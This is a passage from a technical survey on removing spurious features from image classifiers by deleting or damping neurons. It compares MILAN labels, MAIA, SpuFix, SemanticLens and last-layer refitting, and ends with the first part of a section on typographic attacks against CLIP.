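Ranking neurons by how much speckle changes them worked worse than attribution in SARMAE, but far better than chance. In a second model, trained on ordinary photographs, this ranking recovered −1.1% or 4.4%, depending on how the researchers scaled the input, while attribution recovered 18.0% or 12.1%. The printed-name test for image classifiers also ranks neurons by how much they change, and may therefore also choose neurons poorly. An editor could adapt attribution to captions by taking the gap between the printed class's score and the true class's score, and multiplying each neuron's change by the gradient of that gap with respect to the neuron.

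The experiment closest to deletion used a different task, classifying land cover. Adding speckle lowered average precision, a measure of classification quality, from 47.75 to 28.22. Zeroing the 38 selective neurons recovered 1.18 points, about 6% of the loss, but the 95% interval ran from −0.51 to 2.04, so the deletion may have helped a little or not at all.

Speckle also differs from a misleading caption because it hides the right answer instead of suggesting a wrong one, so deleting a caption neuron might work where deleting a speckle neuron does not. The study is better evidence about how to choose neurons than about what deletion can achieve. Its main dependency tests used only one model.

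### Neurons with more than one use

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, and deleting it removes its response to all of them. Suppose a neuron responds to lettering and to railings, and the network uses the railings to recognise bridges. Deleting the neuron might correct the classification of 40 photographs with wrong captions but cause 25 photographs of bridges to be misclassified, for a net gain of 15. The label "text and railings" would be correct, and a keyword search for "text" would select the neuron.

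This may be common, since Mu and Andreas judged 31% of the neurons in their sample polysemantic. Sharkey and colleagues discuss one explanation, the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions as long as each feature is rarely active. Lettering and railings could share a neuron because they seldom appear together, and later layers could use other neurons to tell which one is present. Deleting the shared neuron removes its response to both, regardless of which is present.

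Removing a sparse feature instead of a neuron should reduce the side effects, because a sparse autoencoder is trained to give each feature its own direction. But the autoencoder may not have a feature for the concept the editor wants to remove. Sharkey and colleagues report that, more often than not, no small set of features captures a given useful concept. For instance, autoencoders trained on general text usually lacked good features for a language model's refusal of harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations had them.

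### Information spread over many neurons

A network can also store the same information in many places. Suppose a photograph shows a truck, with the word "airline" in the corner. Ten neurons each respond to the word by adding 0.3 to the score for "airline", and the truck adds 2.0 to the score for "truck". The network answers "airline", by 3.0 to 2.0. Deleting one of the ten neurons lowers the "airline" score to 2.7, and deleting three lowers it to 2.1, so the answer stays the same. Deleting a fourth lowers the score to 1.8 and changes the answer to "truck".

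All ten neurons in this example have correct labels, and each looks irrelevant when the editor removes it alone. An importance score based on single deletions, like the one in the MILAN experiment, would be zero for each of them on this photograph. The most accurate version of the MILAN classifier still had 287 of its 300 text-labelled neurons, so captions could still affect its predictions through many of them.

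Some common training methods may encourage this. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* describes how a network trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, can compensate by copying information into several directions. In the paper's experiments, networks trained with batch normalization, which standardises each channel's activations and is part of the usual ResNet18 design, withstood many more deletions than networks trained without it. Their channels were less selective for single classes but carried more information about the classes overall. Networks that performed better on new data also tended to depend less on individual channels. A well-trained network may therefore be harder to edit by deleting a few neurons.

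Information is not always spread evenly, though. In the speckle study, restoring the whole first layer recovered roughly 80% of the lost correlation on the scenes used to choose the neurons, and the best 2% of neurons in that layer accounted for more than half of that recovery.

An editor can check for leftover information by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the printed word from the remaining activations. If the probe fails, the deletion probably removed the word. Because probes detect correlations and not causes, a successful probe shows that the word can still be recovered from the activations, but not that the network uses it.

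### Later components that compensate

Removing a neuron can fail when other neurons do the same job, because they keep doing it. In some networks, the remaining components also change their behaviour after a deletion and partly restore what was lost. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports this in a language model with 7 billion parameters.

Researchers gave a language model factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured the direct effect, meaning how much the layer's output by itself raises the score of the model's preferred next word. They then replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured all the direct effects again. In their examples, a later attention layer raised the preferred word's score substantially more than before. Some late layers that normally lower that score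 also lowered it less.

As a result, a layer's direct effect poorly predicted what deleting it would do. The researchers expected deletion to do at least as much damage as the loss of the direct effect alone, since it could also disrupt later layers, but for most prompts and layers it did less. They had trained the model without dropout, so the compensation did not come from having parts removed during training.

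In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same behaviour when removing single attention heads on general text. They define self-repair as the actual change in the correct word's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

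Experiments that removed attention heads found self-repair in several families of models, meaning that later components compensated for the missing head. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied a great deal from one word to the next, but sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution and the model did better without it. Part of the compensation came from small groups of neurons that normally erase earlier components' output and erased less of it once the head was gone. These neurons differ from prompt to prompt, so deleting a fixed list of them as well would not prevent the compensation.

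Another part, possibly 30%, came from LayerNorm, a step that divides the model's internal values by their overall size. Removing a head often makes that size smaller, so the division enlarges everything left. If $S$ and $S'$ are the sizes before and after the deletion, and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect, the change in the score is

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE.$$

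With an invented score of 15, a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02 and a direct effect of 0.5, this gives $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = 0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% change in size offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

Repair by the final LayerNorm matters less when the goal is only to change the model's answer. The LayerNorm enlarges the scores of the caption and the object by the same factor, so it can't put the caption back in front once a deletion has put the object ahead. However, a later head that starts reading the caption could restore the caption's lead.

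Both studies used language models. Image transformers, including many versions of CLIP, also have attention heads and LayerNorm, so they could behave the same way. ResNet18 has neither, and its batch normalization uses fixed averages after training, so it cannot rescale the remaining activations in response to a deletion. Redundancy is therefore more likely than self-repair to explain the accuracy that MILAN's edit did not recover.

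### Replacement values that disturb the next layer

Deleting a neuron by setting its activation to zero can also do harm, because zero may be far from the neuron's usual value. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1.9 on photographs without text and 2.9 on photographs with text, and one photograph in ten contains text, so its mean activation is 2.0. If its outgoing weight is 0.5, zeroing it lowers the next unit's input by 1.0 on average, and by 0.95 even on photographs without text. If that unit normally receives 0.6 on a photograph without text, it would now receive −0.35, and a unit that cuts off negative inputs would output zero.

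Mean ablation sets the neuron to 2.0 on every photograph. This raises the next unit's input by 0.05 on photographs without text and lowers it by 0.45 on those with text. The average shift is zero, but the change is nine times larger on photographs with text.

But a mean of 2.0 can also come from a neuron whose activation is 0 on nine photographs in ten and 20 on the tenth. Zeroing this neuron changes nothing on photographs without text, while mean ablation raises the next unit's input by 1.0 on every one, as if each contained a little lettering. Many convolutional networks turn negative activations into zeros, so they plausibly contain neurons like this. That might explain why zeroing did less damage than mean ablation in the CIFAR-10 networks. Before choosing a value, an editor should look at the neuron's activations on ordinary photographs.

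Li and Janson separate two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information about the current input, which is what the editor intends. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put later layers in a state that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they propose optimal ablation, which uses the constant that changes the model's answers least:

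$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X, a),\ \mathcal{M}(X)\big)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the edited model's output is from the original's. Optimal ablation replaces the component's value with the constant that gives the lowest loss, so it does at least as well as replacing it with zero or the mean. It also does at least as well as resample ablation, which inserts the component's value from a random other input, because the average loss over many constants cannot be lower than the loss of the best one. All four methods remove the same information, so any damage beyond that of optimal ablation must come from spoofing.

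They compared the methods on GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. They also tried a more careful replacement designed for this task, which takes the component's value from the same sentence with different names.

| Method | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with the different-names method |
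|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about 89% of the damage from zeroing and 67% of the damage from mean ablation came from the inserted value rather than the lost information. But the choice between zeroing and mean ablation hardly mattered in the speckle study, where setting the 38 selective neurons to their means raised average precision by 1.13 points, almost the same as zeroing them.

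Optimal ablation comes close to retraining. Setting a neuron to a constant amounts to zeroing it and adding a fixed number to each unit it feeds, so fitting the constant is like fitting those numbers. The method is also meant to preserve the original model's answers, including those based on captions, so an editor removing caption neurons should fit the constant on photographs without captions.

### Features that some classes need

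Even a neuron with one meaning, no copies and a harmless replacement value can be the wrong one to delete, because a feature may be spurious for one class and essential for another. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) gives the example of a neuron that appears to detect mountains. Mountains are only a common background for the classes "alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot", but they are part of the subject for "valley" and "volcano". Deleting the neuron would stop the network from guessing "ski" because of a mountain, but would probably make it worse at recognising volcanoes.

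The example comes from a survey of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each class, the researchers took the five most predictive neurons in the layer just before the output. Five online workers judged whether each neuron responded to the object itself or to something separate from it (a spurious feature), and the majority decided. Of the 5,000 pairs of class and neuron, 630 were spurious. The spurious pairs spanned 357 classes, and for 15 of those classes all five neurons were spurious.

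The workers judged each neuron in relation to a particular class, but an editor who searches labels by keyword judges the neuron alone. The label "mountains" is correct for every class, so it can't show for which classes the neuron should be removed. The same problem applies to neurons that detect text, because ImageNet's classes include menus and websites, where writing is part of the object. In CLIP, an edit that blocks misleading words can also make the model worse at reading useful ones.

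A spurious feature can help a network recognize the class for which it is spurious. Singla and colleagues describe photographs of matches in which the flame is so bright that it hides the matchstick. The flame is spurious because it is not part of the stick, but it may be the best evidence of a match left in the picture. Deleting flame detectors would make the network less accurate on these photographs.

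If a neuron is in the layer before the output, an editor could zero one of its outgoing weights instead of removing it. Each of those weights leads to a single class, so the editor could zero the mountain neuron's weight to "ski" and keep its weight to "volcano". This needs no retraining, but it doesn't work in earlier layers, where one weight can affect many classes. Singla and colleagues trained new models instead of trying this, adding noise outside the essential parts of each picture. Their training improved accuracy by about 12 points on test pictures with noise in those regions, without lowering accuracy on unaltered pictures.

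### What a validation set can reveal

If the replacement value disturbs the next layer, accuracy on ordinary validation photographs will usually fall, because the disturbance affects photographs with and without text. If accuracy falls after zeroing but not after mean ablation, the replacement value was probably the cause. Accuracy will also fall if the removal loses a second feature, such as railings, provided that enough of the photographs contain it.

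Damage to a few classes is easy to miss in the average accuracy. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so if accuracy on volcanoes falls from 80% to 60%, the network misclassifies 10 more photographs out of 50,000, and overall accuracy falls by only 0.02 percentage points. The editor has to compare accuracy class by class, and even then a drop of two or three photographs in one class may be due to chance.

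Tests on ordinary photographs don't reveal redundancy or self-repair. Accuracy stays the same because the network still reads the captions, and whoever removed the neuron may conclude that the deletion was safe. The failure shows up only in tests on photographs with wrong captions, where accuracy won't rise after the deletion.

That result alone doesn't explain why the edit failed. If later neurons respond differently to captions after the deletion, they may be compensating. If they respond as before, either other neurons carry the same information or the network never used the deleted ones. Deleting all the text-labelled neurons together can help separate these two cases, since deleting redundant neurons as a group should have an effect that deleting them one at a time doesn't.

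Neither kind of photograph can reveal that an edit has damaged the network's ability to recognise something that appears in none of them. For example, testing on a validation set with no road signs can't show that an edit meant to remove the influence of captions has also stopped the network from reading road signs.

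## Do other ways of choosing what to remove from an image classifier work better?

On pictures of dogs with misleading backgrounds, selecting neurons with an automated agent that ran experiments on each one worked better than selecting them by MILAN's labels. The agent's selection raised a classifier's accuracy from 73.1% to 83.7%, while the label-based selection raised it to 78.6%. But the researchers also refitted the last layer in both cases, so removal alone does not explain these gains.

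Methods that leave the weights unchanged have achieved less. Removing directions that people had marked as spurious made ImageNet classifiers somewhat less dependent on them, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Deleting 40 labelled neurons from a skin-cancer classifier barely reduced its sensitivity to the features named in the labels. When researchers also tried extra training on the same problem, it usually worked at least as well as removal.

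### An agent that experiments on neurons

In MAIA, GPT-4V (a version of GPT-4 that accepts images) investigates one neuron at a time. It writes short programs that fetch the neuron's exemplars, generate new pictures, edit existing ones and record the neuron's activation on each. It then uses the results to revise its hypothesis and runs another experiment. On 85 artificial neurons whose true concepts the researchers knew, human judges preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons.

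*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) uses MAIA to repair a classifier trained on Spawrious. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes this dataset as synthetic but photorealistic pictures of four dog breeds in six environments. Each breed tends to appear with a particular background in the training pictures, but the pairings are different in the test pictures. A network that recognises corgis partly by the sand around them will therefore make mistakes when the corgis stand in snow.

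The researchers trained a ResNet18 on 22,810 pictures and kept 2,534 for validation, with the same misleading pairings. They then chose among the 512 neurons in the layer just before the output:

1. They fitted a logistic regression from the neurons to the breeds, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and tuned the penalty until 50 neurons remained.
2. MAIA examined each of the 50 and classified it as "selective" or "spurious". It kept 22.
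3. They fitted a new logistic regression to those 22 neurons, without the penalty, on the same validation pictures.

The third step refits the last layer, so the method does more than remove neurons. The paper doesn't report results for zeroing the rejected neurons while keeping the original output weights, so it is unclear how much accuracy the selection would recover without the refit.

MAIA's instructions also define "spurious" more broadly than usual. A neuron counts as selective only if it responds to a single breed in a variety of settings, and MAIA should answer "spurious" when in doubt. It would therefore reject a neuron that responds to floppy ears on two breeds, even if the background doesn't affect that neuron. The instructions name five environments and define any dependence on things other than dogs as spurious. The researchers had therefore already decided that the background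 should not count, and MAIA had to find out which neurons depended on it.

| How the researchers chose the neurons | Neurons | Pictures used for the fit | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, no refit | 512 | – | 73.1% |
| Penalty alone | 50 | Misleading pairings | 77.9% |
| Penalty alone | 22 | Misleading pairings | 75.7% |
| At random from the 50 | 22 | Misleading pairings | 70.5% ± 5 |
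| MILAN captions about dogs | 23 | Misleading pairings | 78.6% |
| GPT-4V captions about dogs | 23 | Misleading pairings | 69.0% |
| MAIA | 22 | Misleading pairings | 83.7% |
| Penalty, tuned on balanced pictures | 147 | 320 balanced pictures | 83.0% |
| Penalty alone | 22 | 320 balanced pictures | 86.5% |

Random selection is the cleanest control for MAIA, because the researchers picked the same number of neurons from the same 50 and refitted them in the same way. Over 100 repetitions, average accuracy was 13.2 points below MAIA's, so it matters a good deal which neurons remain, not just how many. The comparison with the original network is less informative, since accuracy had already reached 77.9% before anyone examined the neurons.

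For the MILAN comparison, the researchers read the captions of the 50 neurons and kept those about dogs. Accuracy was only 0.7 points higher than with the fit to all 50. When GPT-4V wrote the captions from the exemplars instead, accuracy fell below that of the original network, even though GPT-4V was much better at captioning than MILAN.

A plausible explanation is that better captions can't separate two things that always appear together in the exemplars. If the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly all show corgis on sand, "corgi" describes them correctly whether the neuron responds to the dog, the sand or both. MAIA can generate an image of a corgi in snow and check whether the neuron still responds. But the table has only one result for each labeller, all on a single network, and accuracy varied by about 5 points between random selections, so part of the gap between the two sets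 of captions may be due to chance.

MAIA sometimes stops testing after it generates one picture that activates a neuron strongly, and writes a description that fits only that picture. Its image tools also sometimes fail to make the change it requests. Descriptions improved when the researchers used a stronger image generator, so an agent built from current models might choose which neurons to remove better than MAIA did in 2024.

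### Refitting the last layer on balanced pictures

The last two rows of the table come from a simple version of Kirichenko and colleagues' Deep Feature Reweighting. The MAIA researchers drew ten balanced sets of 320 pictures, refitted the last layer on each set without using neuron descriptions, and averaged the results.

With 22 neurons, refitting on balanced pictures beat MAIA by 2.8 points, but the researchers took the number 22 from MAIA's selection. When they tuned the penalty on the balanced pictures instead, the fit typically kept 147 neurons and scored 83.0%, practically the same as MAIA's 83.7%. The 83.0% is the fairer figure for an editor who has balanced pictures but no agent. Kirichenko and colleagues' original method might have done better, because it combines fits on several balanced subsets and the MAIA researchers used only one.

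MAIA's claimed advantage is that it needs no balanced pictures. Someone who doesn't know about a shortcut can't collect pictures that break it, and for medical scans such pictures may be rare. But in this experiment MAIA had an image generator that could draw each breed in any of the environments. It could also have produced a few hundred balanced pictures for refitting the last layer directly. The paper does not test this method, which would be the most natural competitor.

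Le, Schlötterer and Seifert found that refitted models depended on spurious features, and this dependence could also remain after MAIA's selection. A neuron that passes MAIA's tests may still respond slightly to the background, and refitting on misleading pictures can train the network to use that response.

### People who judge each neuron

A person can look at a neuron's exemplars and decide directly whether it responds to the object. Singla and Feizi (2021) had people do this for 232 ImageNet classes in *Salient ImageNet*, the forerunner of the 1,000-class survey that found the mountain neuron.

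They began with a ResNet50 that its developers had trained to resist computed pixel changes, because the neurons of such networks tend to match things that people can recognise. For each class, they averaged each neuron's activation over the pictures that the network assigned to that class, multiplied the average by the neuron's weight to the class, and kept the five neurons with the highest products. Online workers then judged these neurons as in the later survey, using heat maps that showed where each neuron responded and altered pictures that exaggerated whatever activated it.

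The workers marked 160 of the 1,160 pairs of class and neuron as spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. In a second study, the researchers extended the set from the five pictures that the workers saw to 65 per neuron, and the same feature was present in 95% of cases. However, Singla and Feizi warn that the procedure may miss shortcuts with no particular location in the picture, such as a person's gender.

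They used the annotations to test other networks and did not delete any neurons. They added a little noise to the part of a picture where a spurious or core neuron responds, and measured how far accuracy fell. For the class "drake" (a male duck), noise on any one spurious feature lowered an ordinary ResNet50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any one core feature lowered it by less than 5%. Across all classes, the four standard networks they tested lost about as much accuracy from noise in spurious regions as from noise in core regions.

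These results show that the networks use the spurious features, but not that deleting neurons would help. The annotations also apply only to neurons in the robust ResNet50. Neuron 820 in another network would respond to something else, so the annotations can't be used to choose which neurons to delete from any other classifier.

*Diffexplainer* (2024) automatically generates a picture of what each neuron responds to and compares the pictures with the workers' judgements. For the class "marmot", the pictures showed rocks for the two neurons that workers had marked as spurious and features of the animal for the three they had marked as core. Automation like this could reduce human checking.

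### SpuFix: removing directions that people have marked

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, used human judgements to develop an edit that works on other classifiers. They looked for harmful features, counting a feature as harmful only if it alone is enough to make the network predict the class. The network can classify a photograph of a bird feeder with no bird as "hummingbird", and graffiti as "freight car".

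They also judge directions instead of single neurons, reasoning that a network with 2,048 neurons in its last hidden layer and 1,000 classes has to use many neurons for several purposes. When they compared the two approaches on the same robust network, the five most important neurons for "hummingbird" all picked out similar pictures, and none revealed the bird feeder.

#### Splitting a class score into parts

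Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations in the last hidden layer and $w_k$ the weights that connect them to class $k$. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives a list of contributions to the score:

$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x)$$

The researchers compute this list for every training picture of the class and run a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the lists vary most. For hummingbirds, one direction separates pictures with a feeder from those without. The class score then becomes a sum over directions,

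$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant},$$

where $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ is the amount that direction $l$ adds to the score for picture $x$, compared with an average training picture of the class.

For each class, a researcher looked at ten directions. Each direction came with the five training pictures that scored highest on it, heat maps, and an image that the program had generated by starting from plain grey and increasing the direction's contribution as much as possible. If the generated image showed a feeder and no bird, that was strong evidence of a harmful feature. Reviewing a class took about 45 seconds, and reviewing all of ImageNet took about 13 hours. A second person checked the positive findings, which left 322 spurious directions in 233 classes.

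#### The edit

SpuFix subtracts what a spurious direction adds to its own class, but only when the amount is positive:

$$f_k^{SpuFix}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\, 0\}$$

Here $S_k$ is the set of directions that people marked as spurious for class $k$. As an invented example, suppose the feeder direction adds 4 to the hummingbird score on the fifth of hummingbird pictures that show a feeder and −1 on the rest, which averages to zero. A picture of a bee on a feeder scores 12 for "hummingbird" and 10 for "bee". SpuFix lowers the hummingbird score to 8, so the classification changes to "bee". The researchers show pictures of bees on feeders that networks classify as hummingbirds.

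The edit changes only the score of the class for which the feature is spurious, so it avoids the problem with the mountain neuron, which some classes need. But it doesn't remove the feature's influence completely. In the example, a picture with a feeder still gets a hummingbird score 1 point higher than a picture without one, because SpuFix reduces the feature's contribution down to the class average, and some of the pictures in that average contain feeders.

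To edit a different classifier, the program searches for the direction that best follows the same feature there. With $\tilde{\psi}_k$ for the new classifier's list of contributions and $\bar{\tilde{\psi}}_k$ for its average over the class, the direction is

$$b_l^{(k)} \propto \sum_{s} \big(\tilde{\psi}_k(x_s) - \bar{\tilde{\psi}}_k\big)\, \alpha_l^{(k)}(x_s),$$

where the sum runs over the training pictures of class $k$. Each picture counts in proportion to how much of the feature the robust network detected in it. Nobody has to label anything again, and the new classifier's weights stay as they are.

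#### Results on Spurious ImageNet

The researchers built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, from real photographs that show a spurious feature but not the object. It covers 100 of the features, with 75 photographs each. They measured an AUC for each class. For hummingbirds, this is the probability that a test picture of a hummingbird gets a higher hummingbird score than a picture with only the feeder. A network that did not use the feature would have an AUC close to 1.

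| Classifier | Pictures used in training | Mean AUC before and after SpuFix | ImageNet accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.630, 0.763 | 57.4%, 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803, 0.819 | 84.8%, 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 0.882, 0.907 | 87.1%, 87.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910, 0.913 | 87.0%, 87.0% |
| ViT-L/14 CLIP | LAION-2B, then ImageNet | 0.912, 0.914 | 88.2%, 88.2% |

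SpuFix improved every classifier in the researchers' comparison that had a final round of training on ImageNet. Apart from the robust networks, none of these lost more than 0.1 points of accuracy. Edits without retraining rarely work on so many different networks, but the gains are small for the stronger ones.

The robust ResNet50 gained far more than the others, but the test is biased in its favour. The researchers found most of the test photographs by ranking a large collection by $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ in that network, the same quantity that SpuFix subtracts from the network's score. The other classifiers' gains are a better guide to what to expect elsewhere. A higher AUC also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since a picture of a feeder can get a lower hummingbird score than before and still be classified as "hummingbird".

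The robust network lost 0.6 points of accuracy, which the researchers consider partly a good sign. In the cropped test pictures for classes such as "puck", the object is often outside the frame, and the network had been using the surroundings to get the answer. The drop still matters to anyone who needs such pictures classified correctly.

More varied training data made a larger difference than SpuFix. ConvNeXt-L's score rose from 0.803 to 0.910 when its developers pretrained it on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection in which bird feeders and some other spurious features have their own classes. With SpuFix alone, the same design reached only 0.819. Training a large network on more pictures takes far more resources than 13 hours of labelling, but the two methods can be combined.

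### Searching by meaning in a skin-cancer classifier

SemanticLens places neurons in the same space as written descriptions, so an editor can start with a list of features that a network should and should not use. For each neuron, it computes the similarity to the nearest acceptable description and to the nearest spurious one, then combines these with a measure of how much the neuron contributes to each prediction. The editor can then see which spurious features matter most for a class without reading every neuron's label.

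Dreyer and colleagues tested this on a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, that separates melanoma from other skin conditions. They described its neurons with a version of CLIP trained on skin images and found neurons for rulers, blue plasters and reddened skin. The network used red skin and plasters as evidence against melanoma and rulers as weak evidence for it.

They tried two remedies. One was to prune 40 of the 512 neurons in the last hidden layer, chosen by their labels, without retraining. The other was to use the neurons' exemplars to find and remove training pictures that contained these artefacts, then retrain the network while pasting artefacts onto random pictures. The random pasting stops an artefact from predicting the diagnosis.

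Pruning and retraining both improved accuracy on test pictures without artefacts, which for melanoma rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. Retraining greatly reduced the network's sensitivity to added rulers, plasters and a reddish tint, while pruning reduced it only slightly. After pruning, the tint still lowered accuracy on non-melanoma pictures by more than 20%.

The tint can affect the pruned network only through the 472 remaining neurons. If red skin counts as evidence against melanoma, a reddish tint should help the network classify non-melanoma pictures, but it caused the network to misclassify many of them. The remaining neurons therefore probably respond to the tint in a way the label "red skin" doesn't capture. A tint changes every pixel, so it may affect far more neurons than a plaster in one corner does.

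Someone who tested the network only on ordinary test pictures would have concluded that the pruning worked. The labels were still valuable, because the researchers used them to find the artefacts and the training pictures that contained them. For this network, the labels were more useful for deciding how to retrain than what to delete.

### Choosing neurons without labels

An editor with pairs of clean and misleading pictures can skip the descriptions and measure which neurons react. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, define a neuron's sensitivity as

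$$\sigma_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{d_i}\,\big\lVert f_i(x_n) - f_i(x'_n)\big\rVert_1,$$

where $x'_n$ is the misleading version of picture $x_n$ and $d_i$ is the number of cells in the neuron's activation grid. This is nearly the same as the printed-name test, except that increases and decreases in activation can't cancel out. In their experiments, the misleading pictures contained tiny pixel changes computed to fool the network, not captions or backgrounds.

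They multiplied the outputs of the 10% most sensitive neurons in a CIFAR-10 classifier by a number $\beta$, where 1 changes nothing and 0 would remove the neurons' outputs entirely. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen less sensitive neurons. At $\beta = 0.95$, both versions had about the same accuracy on clean pictures, but damping the sensitive neurons gave better accuracy on attacked ones. At $\beta$ of about 0.7, the network with damped sensitive neurons stopped working even on clean pictures, while the comparison network could still classify.

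So the neurons that an attack disturbs most are also neurons that the network needs for ordinary recognition. Deleting them entirely would be a poor remedy, but reducing them slightly can help. This fits the harm from complete removal described earlier. Most of the MILAN-style experiments try only full deletion. An editor could easily test a few values of $\beta$ on neurons chosen by their captions too, because this requires no training.

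Zhang and colleagues propose stabilising the sensitive neurons instead of removing them. They also report results for adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked pictures. This raised accuracy under the weakest attack they list from 20.6% to 72.2%, but lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 91.1% to 85.1%. Slightly damping existing neurons has a far smaller effect on robustness.

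Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning for Robust DNNs*, select neurons without using neuron labels, but they also retrain the network. Their method uses gradients to estimate how much each part of an input contributes to the prediction, and separates training examples that look reliable from those that look corrupted. It then prunes the neurons that respond most to the corrupted examples and fine-tunes the network on the reliable ones. On CIFAR-10 with some class labels deliberately made wrong, they report accuracy about 10 points higher than standard retraining and, in some settings, up to 47% less retraining time.

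The gain comes from the whole procedure, including fine-tuning on cleaner data, which would probably help by itself. The method also targets wrong class labels, which conflict with the rest of the data. A shortcut is harder to find this way because it agrees with the right answer in almost every training picture. The captions in the MILAN experiment were never wrong during training, so a program that looks for corrupted examples would be unlikely to flag them.

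Neither of these works compares its selection with neurons chosen by description. The speckle study made a similar comparison, but mainly by restoring neurons' clean values. That comparison would be worth repeating with deletion, on Spawrious or on printed captions.

### The methods side by side

Only the figures in the first three rows below can be compared with one another, because they share a dataset and a measure. The other rows cover different networks, tests and kinds of misleading input.

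| Method | What it needs | What it removes | Retraining? | Accuracy gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIA on Spawrious | GPT-4V, image tools and ordinary validation pictures | 490 of 512 neurons, 28 of them after experiments | Yes, the last layer | 73.1% to 83.7% with changed backgrounds |
| MILAN captions on Spawrious | Captions and a person to read them | 489 of 512 neurons | Yes, the last layer | 73.1% to 78.6% with changed backgrounds |
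| Last-layer refit on Spawrious | 320 balanced pictures | Neurons that the penalty sets to zero, typically 365 of 512 | Yes, the last layer | 73.1% to 83.0% with changed backgrounds |
| Singla and Feizi's annotations | Five workers for each pair of class and neuron | Nothing | No | None, used only for testing |
| SpuFix | About 13 hours of labelling, and ImageNet's training pictures | The positive contribution of 322 directions to their classes | No | Mean AUC up by 0.002 to 0.133; ordinary accuracy between 0.7 points lower and 0.1 higher |
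| SemanticLens pruning | A CLIP model for skin images and a list of concepts | 40 of 512 neurons | No | Melanoma accuracy on clean pictures 71.4% to 72.8%; still falls by over 20% on non-melanoma pictures with a red tint |
| Damping by sensitivity | Pairs of clean and attacked pictures | Part of the output of the 10% most sensitive neurons | No | Slight damping helps on attacked pictures; stronger damping destroys clean accuracy |
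| Jin and colleagues' pruning | Training data that the program can sort into reliable and corrupted | Neurons sensitive to corrupted examples | Yes, fine-tuning | About 10 points above standard retraining on CIFAR-10 with wrong class labels |

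## Does the idea carry over to CLIP, which written words can mislead?

Removing components makes CLIP harder to mislead with written words, and it has recovered more of the lost accuracy than the MILAN experiment did. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) removed between 8 and 29 attention heads from each of five CLIP models. Without retraining, the edited models regained 60% to 73% of the accuracy they had lost to misleading words. But the researchers chose the heads by measuring where each one attends, not by using automated labels. The edited models also became much worse at reading text that a user might want them to read.

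### How a written word changes CLIP's answer

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training on matching pairs, 400 million in the original CLIP, makes the two lists similar when an image and a text belong together. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the caption whose list is most similar to the picture's. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, write the probability of class $i$ as

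$$p(i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(w_i, x)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(w_j, x)/\tau)},$$

where $x$ is the picture's list, $w_i$ is the caption's list, $\cos$ is their cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a number learned in training.

Reading probably helps CLIP match pictures with captions, since the caption of a photograph of a shop, for example, often includes the name on the sign. CLIP can therefore learn this shortcut without anyone planting it, whereas the MILAN researchers planted theirs with printed class names. The picture's list then reflects both the objects and the words, and a word can outweigh the object it is written on.

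Azuma and Matsui give an example in which CLIP classifies a dog as a mouse when the dog has a tag with "mouse" written on it. Goh and others described the same kind of typographic attack in 2021, using an apple with "iPod" written on it. When Azuma and Matsui printed wrong class names on the pictures in ten image collections, CLIP's average accuracy fell from 61.6% to 34.6%.

Very small changes in similarity can change CLIP's answer. Suppose the tagged dog has a similarity of 0.27 to "a photo of a dog" and 0.29 to "a photo of a mouse", and $\tau$ is 0.01. With only these two classes, the probability of "mouse" is $e^{29}/(e^{29} + e^{27})$, or 88%. If an edit lowers the similarity to "mouse" by 0.03 and leaves the other unchanged, the probability of "dog" rises to 73%. An edit can therefore correct the answer without completely removing the word's effect, as long as the similarity to the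 correct label ends up highest.

### From neurons to attention heads

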